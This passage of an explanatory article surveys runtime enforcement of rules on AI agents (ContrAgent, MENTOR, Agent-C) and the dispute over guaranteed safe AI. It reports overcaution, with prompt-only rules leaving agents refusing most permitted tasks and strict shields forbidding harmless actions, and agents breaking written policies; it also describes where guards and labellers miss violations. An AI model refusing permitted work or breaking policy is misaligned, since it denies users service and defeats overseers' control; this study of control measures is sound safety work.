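| Rules in the prompt | 87 / 100 | 73 / 83 | 18 / 84 | 64 / 94 |
| Second model as judge | 68 / 100 | 12 / 100 | 6 / 96 | 24 / 98 |
| ContrAgent | 78 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 98 |

When the rules were only in the prompt, the model became too strict. With ten or more rules, it completed only 18% of the tasks that the rules allowed. ContrAgent caused almost no such loss, except on tasks with one or two rules. With a weaker version of Gemini, safety fell from 94% to 45% when the rules were in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

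Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded sessions in which agents had broken a procedure, and the contracts detected only about 75% of them. They attribute the misses to rules that no contract expressed.

### How many real rules can a program enforce?

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61% had no stated rules. Another 24% had only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word, and no guard can enforce such goals by logic alone.

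They then examined individual requirements for an airline agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. Language models generated the medical rules, because that benchmark had none. Excluding sentences that were not requirements on the agent, a program could enforce 42 of 51 airline requirements, 17 of 18 car requirements and 34 of 57 medical requirements, or 74% overall. Most of these needed only a simple check inside the tool, such as whether the customer cancelling a ticket owns it. Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements, all medical, needed temporal logic or tracking information through the system.

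This suggests that many companies should start with ordinary checks and add a synthesised shield only where the sequence of calls and unfinished duties matter. The count also depends on how engineers implement a rule. For example, Kamath and colleagues express who owns a customer order as a condition on earlier calls, while a check inside the tool can compare two customer numbers directly.

The requirements that Hong and colleagues could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, common sense and the order of a conversation. Some become enforceable if a designer makes them stricter. For instance, an agent that may offer compensation only when a customer asks for it could wait until the customer types the exact word "compensation". That rule is easy to check, but the agent would not offer compensation to customers who ask for their money back in other words.

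In these tests, the agents succeeded at least as often with enforcement as without it. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% on the car tasks and from 59% to 67% on the medical-records tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o rose from 36% to 48% and GPT-5 from 68% to 70%, but with only 50 tasks neither difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a clear explanation keeps the agent from ending with a wrong result and lets it try again.

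### What the guarantee covers

In classical synthesis, an engineer writes the specification and sensors detect the events. MENTOR uses language models to translate the manual into formulas and to label events, so its proof guarantees correct verdicts only if the formulas capture the manual and the labels describe what happened.

Three language models write MENTOR's specification in a loop. One translates the manual into formulas and constraints. Another generates sample sessions and uses the manual to judge whether each is compliant. A conventional program checks these judgements against the formulas, and the third model helps to settle disagreements. The loop ends when the judgements and formulas agree or after a fixed number of rounds. Agreement shows only that the formulas fit the samples, so the loop will not detect an error if two models misread the manual in the same way.

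The choice of translator made a large difference on the operations tasks, where Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks with formulas by Claude Opus 5 but on only 34% with formulas by Sonnet, a smaller Claude model. In retail, Sonnet's formulas did slightly better than those of Opus. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules for Agent-C and got the same scores as with handwritten rules, though the model tended to add unnecessary checks. Xiao and colleagues had people review every contract before use.

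During a task, another language model, the labeller, translates the request and any free-text results into events. If it labels 700 km as a short distance, MENTOR will apply the rule for short distances and wrongly forbid the flight. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, Qwen3 solved 80% of the patient tasks in all three attempts. With most open-weight labellers, Qwen3 solved 7% or less, far below its score without a shield. With a small labeller trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it solved 68%, so labelling does not require a large model.

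A formula that accurately translates a policy can also be stricter than necessary. Xiao and colleagues used contracts to check recorded customer-service sessions against the written policies. By this standard, Claude 3.7 completed no task reliably without a violation. Almost all of its successful sessions broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its scores in the three domains rose from 0% to 59%, 26% and 19%. The company that wrote such a rule has to decide whether it should be enforced.

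### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, makes the broader proposal that powerful AI should be deployed only with guarantees of this type. It calls for a model of how the system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that provides a proof or a quantitative bound on the risk. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to models of the world rather than to the world itself. In his view, adequate models and specifications are unattainable for the most important threats, because nobody can describe a human body or a society precisely enough to prove that an action will do no harm.

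Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in 2025 that its guarantees were always meant to be relative to a model. She argued that a model can be useful without being exact if it accounts for what its builders do not know, and that work can begin in limited domains. A travel agent with a fixed list of tools works in such a domain, and the five benchmarks in which Hong and colleagues found general, checkable rules all concerned specialised agents of this kind. Under Ammann's approach, builders who know less about a setting must allow for more outcomes in their model, so the verifier will reject more harmless actions, as the shield for the hot-water tank did.
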